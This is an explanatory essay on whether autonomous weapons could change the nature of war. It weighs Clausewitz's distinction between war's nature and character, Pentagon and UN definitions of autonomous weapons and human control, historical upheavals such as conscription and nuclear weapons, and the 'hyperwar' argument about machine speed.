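# Could Autonomous Weapons Change the Nature of War?

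## The question and the terms it uses

Military thinkers usually hold that the way people fight wars keeps changing, but that war itself is always violent, uncertain and political. Autonomous weapons, which once activated select and attack targets without further human action, have led some of them to doubt that war itself stays the same. Two American defence officials, Robert Work in 2017 and Jim Mattis in 2018, did much to make this doubt prominent.

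Work was Deputy Secretary of Defense, and the Pentagon's foremost advocate of artificial intelligence, when he spoke at an AI conference at the Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre in Maryland. He told the audience that people in the armed forces widely agreed that AI and robots would change how they fight, but that he had come to believe "it is also going to change the nature of war". Breaking Defense reported in *War Without Fear* that he presented this as a confession of sin, because his profession treats the nature of war as unchanging, and joked that he had waited until his boss, Mattis, was out of the country.

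Work took his account of war's nature from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose writings most Western officers study. He summarized it as "a collision of will, fear, uncertainty, and chance". He asked how fear plays out when much of the action takes place between unmanned systems, but did not offer an answer. He expected uncertainty to fall in some ways and rise in others. Software could help commanders see a battle more clearly. But an enemy's AI capabilities, unlike a new tank on parade in Red Square, are visible only in combat, so he thought surprise would be "endemic". It was also unclear how AI systems would interact, because nobody had yet run enough of them together in one network to find out.

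Work expected the nature of war to change even while people chose every target. The United States, he said, would not design weapons that decide what to hit. It might launch a weapon with a list of five targets in order of priority, but if the weapon failed to find the fifth, it would not be allowed to pick another and would dive into the ocean or destroy itself. After leaving office, he repeated his claim about the nature of war to Axios in *An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"* (2021), this time stressing that AI would "take out some of the uncertainty around war".

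Mattis, a retired Marine general and Secretary of Defense, was more hesitant. On 17 February 2018, by the dating of Aaron Mehta of Defense News, a reporter on the flight home from Europe asked him whether AI might make war less human in its nature. In the official transcript, the Department of Defense's *Press Gaggle by Secretary Mattis En Route to Washington, D.C.*, he compares the nature of war to H2O: equipment, technology, courage, competence, fear and cowardice, all mixed into something fundamentally unpredictable. The character of war, by contrast, "changes all the time", like a chameleon, to suit its technology and terrain. (Technology turns up on both sides of his line, so the line may be less sharp than he made it sound.)

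The drones in use at the time did not trouble him. *Artificial intelligence poses questions for nature of war* (AFP, 2018) reports his remark that the "unmanned" aircraft is misnamed, since more people fly it than fly a manned one. He saw machines that learn and adapt after their release differently. Even with those, he said, a human has to do something at some point, if only "open the garage door and let them out". If war ever ran completely on automatic pilot, with everyone a spectator, he said, it would no longer serve a political purpose. He ended by saying that he was questioning his own premise that war's nature does not change, and that he did not have the answers yet. He also left open whether fighting without a political purpose would be war with a new nature or not war at all, and theorists still disagree about this.

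Clausewitz fought in the Napoleonic Wars, and his unfinished book *On War* was published in 1832, after his death. He described war as an act of force to make an enemy do our will, and as the continuation of policy by other means. He found three tendencies in every war, which his readers call the trinity: violence and enmity, chance, and subordination to policy. Officers draw on him to distinguish, in the simplest terms, between the *nature* of war, which is what makes something war at all, and its *character*, which is how people fight in a given time and place. Muskets, trenches, radar and drones are part of war's character.

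Everyday usage blurs the nature of war with its character. On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. The Straits Times article *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* presented this as a sign of "the rapidly changing nature of warfare", but its evidence, the use of cheap drones in place of costly platforms, concerns the character of war. Specialists can blur the terms too. In 2019 a US national commission on AI that Work co-chaired invited essays on how AI will change the nature of war, which presupposes that it will. *AI Will Change War, But Not in the Way You Think* (Clifford, 2019) was one of the responses.

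### Weapons, loops and swarms

The Pentagon defines an **autonomous weapon** as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes this definition from Directive 3000.09, the US rulebook on autonomous weapons. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The 2012 version said "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new version drops the word "human", though the new text still defines an operator as a person.

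Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. It detects, attacks and destroys enemy radar emitters. People decide to launch it, but nobody chooses which radar it hits. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the operator of such a weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where. A remotely flown drone is not autonomous if its pilot decides all of this, however advanced the drone is. An autonomous weapon also does not need AI.

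Governments took a long time to agree on a characterization of these weapons. In December 2025 the United Nations expert group on the subject, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), worked from a draft about systems that "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under the draft, a weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the preparatory talks, the group's chair told delegates that it had adopted its final report, with an agreed characterization, by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November the member states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that they had failed to secure a mandate to negotiate a legally binding treaty. A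 month earlier, 163 states had backed a call in a committee of the UN General Assembly to negotiate an instrument, but the convention works by consensus, so a few objectors can block such a mandate.

The **loop** is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, and three common phrases describe a person's role in it. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these phrases to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. It counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous because a person identifies the target, even though the missile completes the attack alone.

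One machine can occupy more than one of these positions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said the operator must make the final call to engage or abort, which puts the operator in the loop. Ukrainian intelligence places Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, at the most autonomous end of the range, reporting that it can perceive, select and attack targets with no operator, even without a radio link. That account comes from Russia's opponent in the war, and a wreck is better evidence of a weapon's capabilities than of how much autonomy its users allowed it.

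The American policy directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which people can exercise before launch. It does not require a human in the loop, although officials often speak as if it did. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called that supposed requirement a myth.

A second loop, the **OODA loop**, comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned theorist. It models a decision as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A pilot in a dogfight sees the other aircraft bank, works out what the move means, chooses a turn, makes it, and looks again. If she completes the cycle faster than her opponent, he keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. Machines can speed up any of the four steps, and this is the basis for predictions of "hyperwar", in which human decisions are almost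 absent from the cycle.

A **swarm** is a group of machines that coordinate with one another, so that a person directs the group and not each member. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The Pentagon's definitions do not settle whether the commander's approval to attack the formation still holds, allowing the swarm to hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

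**Decision-support systems** propose targets or courses of action for a person to accept or reject, and do not fire weapons themselves. Work told Axios about a Pentagon war game in which less-seasoned officers with AI assistance did better than veterans working without it. The result is suggestive, but the account doesn't include the number of games or how they were scored. Axios also raised the concern that commanders may have little freedom to reject the software's advice when a war moves at machine speed.

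### Which decisions, and who makes them

The claim "Machines will make the decisions" is too vague to test, because some decisions in a war are much bigger than others. A *key decision* is a choice that settles whether a side uses force, against whom, on what scale, for what purpose, or when it stops. The war in Ukraine provides an example of each kind, starting with the largest.

| Kind of decision | What it settles | Example |
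|---|---|---|
| Starting a war | Whether to fight at all | Russia's leadership orders the invasion of February 2022 |
| Setting its aims | What the fighting is for | Ukraine's government decides what territory and terms to fight for |
| Escalating or stopping | How far to go, and when to end it | Ukraine attacks airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 |
| Choosing targets | Which people or objects to attack | Drone operators select target groups on their screens |
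| Firing | Whether to strike this object now | The drone detonates by itself on impact |

The last three examples come from one mission, Operation Spiderweb. According to Just Security, its drones could also correct their flight after losing the pilot's signal, and could identify and prioritise targets with onboard computer vision. So software played a part in the fourth kind of decision as well as the fifth. The rows can also overlap in another way, because a single shot at the wrong ship or aircraft may escalate a war that no government meant to widen.

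A machine can make the decisions in the bottom row while people make the others, as with the Phalanx, a close-in gun that American and allied warships carry as a last defence against missiles. A government decides to send the ship and sets its mission. Senior commanders set the rules on when the crew may shoot. The captain, expecting missiles, switches the gun to automatic. From then on the gun uses its own radar to track whatever approaches, checks its speed and path against fixed criteria, and opens fire if they are met, all within seconds. The crew can switch it off, but they have no time to approve each burst.

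The captain's order is an *advance delegation*, in which a person decides beforehand to let a machine use force when stated conditions are met. The captain specifies the kind of target, incoming missiles, and the gun selects the individual missiles. The Department of Defense first set out its policy in the 2012 version of the directive, which allowed supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks. The practice was already familiar. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Healthy Skepticism about the Future of Disruptive Technology and Modern War* (2019) cites the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot, missile-defence systems with some autonomy in their controls.

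A landmine does the same thing without a computer. Whoever lays it chooses the ground, and the fuse sets it off, perhaps years later. The directive excludes mines, but they matter to the argument. If handing over the act of firing were enough to change the nature of war, the mine would have changed it long ago, and it is hard to find anyone who claims that it did. Those who expect autonomous weapons to change it therefore have to show that machines are taking over more than the mine did, either higher in the table or on a far greater scale.

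US targeting doctrine has moved some way up the table, at least on paper. Bloomberg News, in *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reviewed a revision that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision describes a future shift from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Both can be true, because the doctrine concerns a possible future and the reply concerns the present. Neither concerns the table's top rows. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains in a separate note that, under current policy, a human must still assess the surroundings and decide to deploy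 the weapon, which can then operate autonomously.

Whether autonomous weapons could change the nature of war therefore depends on which decisions move to machines and on what "nature" means. Work's weapon with five targets makes very few of the decisions, yet he expected a change because he saw fear and uncertainty as central to war's nature and thought unmanned fighting would disturb both. Mattis gave more weight to political purpose, and he saw that purpose disappear in a case where people had nothing left to do but watch.

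## What the nature and the character of war are, and what would count as a change

Mattis and Work each listed what belongs to the nature of war, but Mattis included equipment and Work did not. Both drew on Clausewitz, whose own account is more exact than theirs but less settled than the officers who quote him tend to assume.

In *On War*, Clausewitz calls war "nothing but a duel on an extensive scale" and asks the reader to picture two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other and leave him unable to resist. From this picture he defines war as the use of force to impose one's will on an opponent. A duel requires the opponent to be attempting the same thing, so shooting prisoners, though violent, is not a duel.

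A duel taken in isolation should escalate to extremes, because each fighter has to match the other's effort. Most real wars, however, go quiet for long periods and stop well short of destroying either side. The American military historian Antulio Echevarria (2017), in *War's Changing Character and Varying Nature*, reads Clausewitz as concluding that war has no inner logic that makes it escalate. Policy determines how far a war goes, according to how much a government will sacrifice for what it wants.

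Clausewitz closed his first chapter by gathering these thoughts into the trinity, which he called "wondrous". Its three tendencies are violence fed by hatred and enmity, chance, which gives a commander's talent room to work, and subordination to policy, which makes war an instrument of reason. He tied enmity more to the people, chance more to the commander and the army, and policy more to the government. These are differences of degree, since generals can also feel hatred and governments can also take chances. He compared the tendencies to separate legal codes, each with deep roots in war itself, but "variable in their relationship to one another". Most later disputes about the nature of war are about whether to emphasize the tendencies' deep roots or their changing relationship.

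### Two natures and a chameleon

Officers learn a distinction between the nature and the character of war that is tidier than the one Clausewitz made. He wrote that war has an objective and a subjective nature. *Globalization and the Nature of War* (Echevarria, 2003) traces this pairing to German philosophy. The objective nature is common to every war: violence, chance, uncertainty and *friction*, Clausewitz's word for the accidents, errors and fatigue that separate real war from war on paper. The subjective nature is specific to a time and place, and includes the armies, their doctrines and their weapons.

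The modern term "nature" roughly matches Clausewitz's objective nature of war, and "character" roughly matches his subjective nature. The modern distinction omits his view that the two constantly affect each other. A new weapon belongs to the subjective nature, but if it makes battles bloodier or the enemy harder to read, it also changes how much violence or uncertainty a war contains. Classifying autonomous weapons as part of war's "character" therefore doesn't show that they leave its nature unchanged.

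In the best-known passage on the subject, Clausewitz calls war more than a chameleon. He wrote in German that war changes its *Natur*, but the 1976 translation by Michael Howard and Peter Paret describes a creature that "slightly adapts its characteristics" to each case. This wording suggests that only the surface changes, and Mattis used the image in that way. Frank Hoffman's 2017–18 article *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* sets the familiar translation beside a closer one, in which war "alters its nature somewhat in each particular case". Hoffman, a former Marine officer at the National Defense University in Washington, adds that the historian Hew Strachan also finds the original stronger than the translation.

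In the German, war alters its nature *somewhat* and *in each particular case*. This describes how one war differs from another, as a border quarrel differs from a fight for survival, not how war as a whole might become something new over the centuries. The sentence then introduces the trinity, whose tendencies Clausewitz thought were present in every war. So the passage shows that Clausewitz thought war's nature varied, but it doesn't support the idea that one of the tendencies could vanish.

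Better evidence that war's nature can change comes from the next chapter of *On War*, which Clausewitz revised between 1828 and 1830. There he calls the nature of war composite and variable. Echevarria infers that a variable nature cannot be immutable. He allows that modern officers may disagree with Clausewitz, but complains that they cite him for a view he did not hold.

### What the theorists disagree about

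Colin Gray, a British-born strategist, was among the firmest defenders of the view that the nature of war does not change. In *The Changing Nature of Warfare?*, Gray (1996) started from a line by the American naval theorist Alfred Thayer Mahan, who wrote that armies and navies must sometimes tear down the superstructure of tactics, but that the foundations of strategy remain "as though laid upon a rock". Three years later Gray wrote more bluntly that "nothing essential changes" in the nature and function of strategy and war (quoted in Hoffman).

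American planners hoped that better information would transform their forces. In response, Gray (2005) cited the German army, which went to war in 1914 and again in 1941 expecting a quick victory. Both times its plan failed, and it had no alternative. Gray argued that surprise recurs in war whatever equipment armies use.

According to Hoffman, the historian Williamson Murray argued that no amount of computing power will make it possible to predict how an enemy will adapt. On this view, uncertainty comes from facing an opponent who thinks, so more data will not remove it. This is a strong argument about uncertainty, but it does not by itself cover hatred or political control, the other parts of the trinity.

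Echevarria accepts nearly all of this. He thinks new weapons will probably never eliminate violence or uncertainty, but that they can increase or reduce either, and that the tendencies of the trinity can change in intensity, proportion and role. Gray and Echevarria could therefore agree about every event in a war and still disagree about whether the nature of war had changed, because they have different thresholds for what counts as a change in its nature.

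### Three standards

Three standards are in circulation, often in the same article.

Under the *removal standard*, war's nature changes only if one of its essential elements disappears. These elements are organised violence between opposing wills, an uncertain course, and a political purpose. A single war that lacked any of them would be enough, because an essential element must be present in every war.

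Under the *degree standard*, war's nature changes if the weight of its elements, or the relation between them, shifts greatly, even if every element is still present. For example, a war in which governments only loosely control the violence has the same elements as one in which they control it closely, but the balance between them is different.

Under the *definition standard*, violence that lacks an essential element of war is not war, so war's nature cannot change. If the fighting lost its political purpose, for example, it would no longer be war.

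The removal and definition standards use the same list of elements, so they are easy to confuse. Mattis's war on automatic pilot, for example, would have lost its political purpose, which would make it war with a new nature under the removal standard but not war at all under the definition standard. The difference depends on what "essential" means. If it means that nothing without the element counts as war, then no war can lose the element, and the removal standard is impossible to meet. Anyone who wants to use the removal standard has to use "essential" in a weaker sense, to mean that every war so far has had the element and that it explains much about how wars go.

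The degree standard has a different weakness, which is that "greatly" is vague. Clausewitz thought the first task of a statesman and a commander was to judge correctly what kind of war they were entering. Echevarria notes that Prussia's leaders failed to do this before Napoleon routed them in 1806. This suggests a working threshold, under which a shift is great enough if leaders who assume the old balance still holds badly misjudge how violent the war will be, what it can be for, or who controls it. Misjudging the range of a gun is not enough, because by that standard every new rifle would change the nature of war.

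Hoffman's position makes sense once the standards are separated. He writes that "autonomy will change the nature of war in several ways", and soon afterwards that war's essence as politically directed violence will be its most enduring aspect. The changes he expects are all changes of degree. Time pressure will force governments to delegate responses to lower echelons, which weakens political direction. Foreign powers will find it easier to manipulate a population. Software will add to the intuition of experienced commanders, and robots that spare soldiers' lives will make it politically easier to use force. For war's essence, he applies something closer to the removal standard and finds that violence, human factors and chance all remain. He also asks whether people set the bar too high when they count only the elimination of a tendency as a change.

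Hoffman later raised the possibility that war's nature could change by gaining an element. The abstract on the Foreign Policy Research Institute's page for *Squaring Clausewitz's Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* calls war's nature "largely enduring" but "not immutable". It adds that machine calculation may, decades from now, deserve recognition as "a new element in war". The removal standard does not cover additions, and the degree standard covers one only if it upsets the balance among the older elements.

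Hoffman says war will remain an instrument of policy as long as people direct it, write the code, and field and maintain the machines. That condition is the weak point in his reassurance, because directing a war is very different from maintaining its machines. A mechanic who services a drone does not decide whom it attacks. Earlier in the article, Hoffman asks whether extreme speed would lead leaders to delegate, weaken or lose political direction, and whether losing it would change war's nature or only its conduct. He predicts that people will still direct the fight, but he does not show how they could at the speed he describes.

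### Gunpowder, conscription and nuclear weapons

Earlier upheavals show how the standards behave, and how high each of them sets the bar for autonomous weapons.

| Upheaval | Removal standard | Degree standard | Definition standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunpowder | No change | Doubtful | Still war |
| Mass conscription after the French Revolution | No change | Change, as Clausewitz himself thought | Still war |
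| Nuclear weapons | No change in any war so far | Change, between nuclear powers | Still war so far; an exchange with no purpose would not be |

Gunpowder changed how soldiers killed each other and from what distance. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde's *L'Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026) places it in a long series of inventions that moved fighters away from their targets, from the sling and the bow to the ballistic missile and the drone. Each caused alarm in its day. In 1139, for example, a church council tried to ban the crossbow as hateful to God. But war with gunpowder was still a political contest between opposing wills, and its battles were as uncertain as before.

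It is harder to say whether gunpowder passes the degree standard. Cannon favoured rulers who could pay for them, and so helped to change who could wage war, but this took centuries and had other causes. The list of military revolutions that Hoffman uses has no entry for gunpowder. MacGregor Knox and Williamson Murray, who drew up the original list, reserved the term for upheavals that "recast society and the state". Murray accepted that revolutions on that scale had happened but still denied that war's nature changes, so he was not using the degree standard.

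Conscription is the best case for the degree standard. In the spring of 1812 Clausewitz and several fellow officers resigned their commissions to avoid serving in the corps that Prussia had to provide to Napoleon. Clausewitz drafted a statement of their reasons, and wrote there and in an 1813 essay on raising a militia that the nature of war had changed. In Echevarria's account of the argument, kings before 1789 had fought with moderation, like two duellists settling a point of honour, and most of their subjects took no part. Then the Revolution stirred up popular passion, and in 1793 the *levée en masse* put the whole citizenry at the disposal of the French state. Napoleon inherited an army of enthusiasts, so he could aim to destroy enemy armies and seek conquest instead of manoeuvring for position and bargaining, as earlier commanders and rulers had done.

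Enmity rose, political aims grew with it, and the people's relation to both the army and the government changed, though no element appeared or disappeared. If we follow Clausewitz, such a shift is a change in the nature of war, and a law and a revolution caused it without any new weapon.

One reason for caution is that the documents of 1812 and 1813 were written on behalf of a group to argue for a policy, although Clausewitz kept to the view in later chapters of *On War*. He also exaggerated the contrast. Frederick the Great's history of the Seven Years' War, which was available to Clausewitz, counts some 853,000 battle deaths across Europe. Modern research suggests that this figure is too high, but the war was hardly half-hearted, and by 1762 it had bankrupted almost every major state involved.

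The degree standard itself also raises a difficulty. Clausewitz thought that the Romans and the Tartars had fought with the same full energy as Napoleon, and that war lost this energy in the eighteenth century and then recovered it. By the degree standard, the nature of war can therefore change and change back, which is odd if a nature is what makes something the thing it is.

The eighteenth century is also a problem for the definition standard. Clausewitz believed that the hatred in that period's wars was largely a pretence by governments while they negotiated. If he was right, those wars nearly lacked enmity, one of his three tendencies, yet he still called them wars. So either a trace of enmity is enough for something to count as war, or enmity should not be part of the definition.

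Nuclear weapons affect the relation between violence and policy. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, almost any use of them would be out of proportion to any objective except, perhaps, survival. It describes how the United States and the Soviet Union worked to avoid any strategy that made a political or military goal depend on using one. Between such powers, the most violent weapons available were no longer usable for ordinary political ends, whereas Clausewitz had assumed that a government could always fit the effort to the aim. This looks like a great shift in how violence relates to policy, and a leader who missed it could have misjudged a war catastrophically.

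Even so, many theorists count nuclear deterrence as a change in war's character. *Techno Fetishism and Meta Rhetoric*, a study from the US Air Force's university press, takes this view and finds no evidence in human history that war's nature has changed. This is correct by the removal standard, since the wars fought after 1945, from Korea to Ukraine, have still been violent, uncertain and political. An all-out nuclear exchange might lose its purpose before it ended, but nobody has fought one. The largest effect of nuclear weapons has been to prevent wars, and a theory of what all wars have in common is poorly suited to describing that effect.

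To meet the degree standard, an advocate of change would need to show that autonomous weapons alter who takes part in a war or what its violence can be for. Conscription and nuclear weapons meet it because each altered one of these. Gunpowder mostly altered how people were killed, so the case for it is weak. The case for an autonomous weapon that only kills faster or from further away is weak for the same reason.

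### Is continuity true by definition?

Critics of the definition standard object that it settles the question by fixing the meaning of a word. If "war" means politically directed violence, then "war will always be political" is true by definition, like "a triangle will always have three sides." Neither discoveries about machines nor military history could then be evidence for or against the claim, which is a problem for its defenders because they cite a great deal of military history.

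The standard reply is that definitions are supposed to do this. *Understanding War's Enduring Nature Alongside its Changing Character* (Mewett, 2014) describes war's nature as what distinguishes war from other kinds of phenomena. Without some fixed description, nobody could say that a Greek phalanx and a Ukrainian drone unit are engaged in the same activity, or learn about one from the other. Similarly, a botanist who defines trees as woody plants can fairly say that no tree lacks wood.

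The reply is good as far as it goes, but many people who believe in war's unchanging nature talk as if they were making a forecast, not stating a definition. In a speech reported by The Hill, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the nature of war is "probably" not going to change, a qualification that a definition would not need. *Techno Fetishism and Meta Rhetoric* expects continuity "as long as warfare is conducted between humans". Bilgin (2023), in *Geleceğin Savaşlarında Yapay Zekâ*, a Turkish study that uses the trinity to assess AI, also expects continuity, because war seems unlikely ever to exclude the human element completely. These forecasts may well be right, but they depend on how much people hand over to machines, and evidence can bear on that.

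A definition of war's nature can also be a bad one. The British historian John Keegan argued that many societies have made war for religious or cultural reasons, so politics was never common to all wars. The Israeli historian Martin van Creveld argued, as Echevarria reports, that Clausewitz's formula leaves out much of what drives wars if "politics" means the rational will of a state, and is an empty cliché if it means anything more. Clausewitz's defenders reply that the trinity describes tendencies, not state institutions, so it also fits militias and terrorist groups. That answers van Creveld's first objection better than his second, because reading "political" more broadly makes the definition harder to refute but also means it rules out less.

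In *The tenth man*, Peter Layton suspects that the claim that war's nature never changes rests on a narrower belief, that infantry decides wars by holding ground, in a way a Greek foot soldier of 2,500 years ago would have recognised. If that is what someone means by war's nature, their definition includes a feature of its character.

Before the Vietnam War, according to Echevarria, a popular view in the US military held that war's nature was nasty, brutal and essentially unchanging. By that definition, guerrilla conflicts were not "valid" wars, and professional forces should avoid them. It encouraged officers to neglect the kind of conflict they were about to fight. The view that policy is central to war's nature took hold largely after Vietnam, so what officers regard as unchanging has changed within living memory.

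The definition standard is coherent, then, but it settles only what to call war. A defender of the definition may decline to use the word for sustained, large-scale killing by machines that serves nobody's purpose, but that doesn't establish whether such killing could one day happen or what would stop it.

### Continuity and rupture in 2026

De Roucy-Rochegonde, who works at the Paris think tank Ifri, gives the fullest recent statement of both sides in an essay published in Ifri's journal in September 2026. Her case for continuity begins with the resemblance between the newest wars and earlier ones. In Ukraine, men fight over a few metres of trench, and the strip along the front that is under drone surveillance resembles the no man's land of 1916. She compares the scale of the bombing of Gaza to that of Dresden and Tokyo, and its aim of breaking an enemy's will to the air-power theories of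 the 1920s and 1930s.

She reports an answer to this from the American strategist Peter Singer. In the Spanish Civil War, both sides also dug trenches and fired rifles, even as tanks, radios and aircraft were emerging. Old methods can remain in use after a major change has begun. But she also points out that if wars full of AI still look like the Somme, AI may be less transformative than people say.

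The advances on Moscow in 1812 and 1941 give some support to that suspicion. The historian Trevor Dupuy, whose figures the Hoover Institution essay cites, found that Napoleon's army advanced about 14 kilometres a day and Hitler's armoured divisions about 10, although engines should have made them much faster. One route and one measure cannot establish much about war in general, but the comparison is a reason for caution about inferring a weapon's effects from its specifications.

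De Roucy-Rochegonde's case for continuity also rests on past predictions that failed. People expected the machine gun to make attack impossible, aircraft to win wars without ground troops, and the atomic bomb to make war obsolete. The argument is that none of these inventions changed what Clausewitz saw as the foundation of war: two sides trying to impose their will by force, for a political end. It holds that AI doesn't change this either, because AI helps to collect, sort and rank information but plays no part in the political choice to use force.

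She objects that this reasoning treats technology as neutral, as if the aim of war stays the same while the tools for achieving it improve. Many philosophers of technology disagree, arguing that tools also shape the people who use them and the ends those people pursue. On this view, AI could change what wars are fought for, who the parties are, and ultimately what war is.

The objection is strong against anyone who thinks of weapons as mere instruments. It is weaker against Clausewitz, who described how Napoleon's new army enlarged his ambitions, and who thought that the conduct of a war affects its political ends. A technology can also reshape a war's political aims, even drastically, without eliminating them. If AI is not neutral, it could change the nature of war, but whether it has done so still has to be shown case by case.

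De Roucy-Rochegonde points to new actors as evidence of a rupture. In March 2026 Hegseth designated the AI company Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain, after a dispute over the limits the company set on military use of its models. She describes this as a private firm exercising a de facto veto over a state's use of a military capability. If war continues policy by other means, she asks, what happens when the means depend on a supplier's consent? She adds that 10 armed groups outside state control had access to armed drones in 2010, and that 469 used drones in attacks in 2025.

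Both developments affect who can fight, but they are weaker evidence of a change in war's nature. Governments have depended before on foreign arms makers, bankers and hired regiments, some of whom refused to help them. Armed groups with drones try to impose their will, usually for political aims, so they fit the trinity as Clausewitz's defenders read it.

Her other argument for rupture is that Clausewitz's duel requires two wills that perceive and test each other, and she doubts that the idea still applies if no one on the battlefield can be hurt or afraid. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt raised a related worry in 1970. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their violence, and so have needed their support. Arendt thought an army of robots could let one man destroy whomever he pleased at the push of a button, and so overturn the primacy of power over violence. This is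 the most serious of the claims by the degree standard, because it describes a new relation between violence and the people on whom political rule depends. In its full form, though, it depends on an army of robots, which does not yet exist.

In her own conclusion, De Roucy-Rochegonde suggests that people should look for the nature of war in whoever wages it instead of in war itself. War is an act of human will. If AI weakens the judgment of those who fight, spreads responsibility until nobody holds it, and reduces their will to approving what a system proposes, then war changes because they have changed. She calls the result a metamorphosis, "perhaps" the first in human history.

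Clausewitz would have disputed the "first", since he announced a change in war's nature in 1812. The argument also depends on a point she can only partly document. She cites research showing that people who hand a mental task to a machine lose some of their own ability at it, as regular users of satellite navigation do with spatial memory, and she applies this to soldiers choosing targets. Even if the finding does apply to them, commanders with poorer judgment would still be pursuing political aims against an enemy who resists. Their poorer judgment could greatly shift the weight of war's elements, which would be a change on the degree standard, but all the elements would still be present. She is less sure of the outcome than the word "metamorphosis" implies. She writes that nobody can yet say what will emerge, or whether people will keep the place in it that made war a human affair.

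## The argument that war will become too fast for people to decide

The claim that machines will push people out of war usually rests on speed. It needs no machine with goals of its own and no government that wants to give up control, only two rivals who are each afraid of being the slower one. The argument has six steps:

1. Machines shorten the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.
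2. The side with the shorter cycle wins.
3. Rivals must therefore hand decisions to machines.
4. People then cannot understand events in time to decide.
5. Human decision belongs to the nature of war.
6. So the nature of war changes.

The first four steps are predictions, so evidence can count for or against them. The fifth is a claim about what war is. Clausewitz's account includes opposing wills and a political purpose, but it does not list human decision as a separate element. Anyone who relies on the fifth step therefore has to show that the wills and the purpose disappear when people stop making decisions during the fighting. The degree standard is easier to meet. It would be met if control over the violence moved so far from governments that leaders who thought they still had it badly misjudged the war.

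*Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* supports the fifth step with history. It argues that the stirrup, firearms, industrialisation and the atomic bomb changed the style and scale of war while humans "remained the sole decision makers and operators". This is roughly true, leaving aside landmines. But a feature that all past wars shared is not necessarily part of war's nature. Every war before 1911 was fought without aeroplanes, and nobody thinks their absence was part of war's nature.

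Motives may be a better guide than speed. Ferguson (2025) tests predictions of "post-human warfare", the theorist Christopher Coker's phrase, against a speech in Thucydides. In the speech, Athenian envoys at Sparta attribute their empire to fear, honour and interest. None of these motives depends on how fast a weapon fires. Kenneth Payne of King's College London nevertheless thinks AI will transform war's essential nature. CNAS's *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) quotes him on a "fused machine-human intelligence" that would begin a new era of decision-making. He is describing people and machines deciding together, so his prediction does not require people to stop making decisions.

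### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

The argument is older than the current interest in AI. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, an article in the US Army War College's journal, Thomas Adams (2001) expected weapons to become too fast, small and numerous for people to direct. He also thought that networks of sensors would send commanders more data than anyone could read. That problem is separate from speed, because it can arise even when a commander has a week to decide.

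John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of the AI company SparkCognition, introduced the word "hyperwar" in its present sense in "On Hyperwar", a 2017 article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*. *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from their later book, defines it as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop. People would give broad instructions, and machines would make thousands of individual decisions without further human input.

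They explain why speed wins with an old military idea. A small force can beat a large one if it is stronger at one place for long enough and the enemy cannot send help in time. Finding such a place means considering the many places where the enemy could reinforce or resupply. Software could do this for a large group of sensors and weapons at once, then bring them together, strike, and scatter them before the enemy responds. If it can do this repeatedly, the small force can defeat the larger one piece by piece.

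Military planners already estimate a "correlation of forces", which compares the strength of the two sides. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain proposes dividing the battlefield into cells of space and time and having software compute this comparison for each cell, updating it as forces move. The software could improve by playing against itself millions of times. Husain argues that no commander could follow thousands of changing figures, and that an enemy that made decisions much more slowly could not respond.

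This is plausible where sensors can find the enemy and numbers can measure his strength. It is less plausible where he hides, lies about what he has, or keeps fighting when, by the numbers, he should stop. Husain's evidence is also mixed. He cites a 2020 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a program beat a human F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights, but he acknowledges that people have questioned whether the rules were fair. A dogfight is also close to the best case for the argument about speed, because the two aircraft manoeuvre against each other within seconds.

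Much of Husain's other evidence is not about speed. He points to Azerbaijan's use of Turkish TB2 drones against Armenian forces, but people flew those drones by remote control, and their advantages were price and endurance. By his figures, a TB2 costs about $2 million and can stay up for 24 hours, while an American attack helicopter costs over $100 million and can loiter for about two and a half hours. He also had a commercial interest in his prediction, because his company developed military AI.

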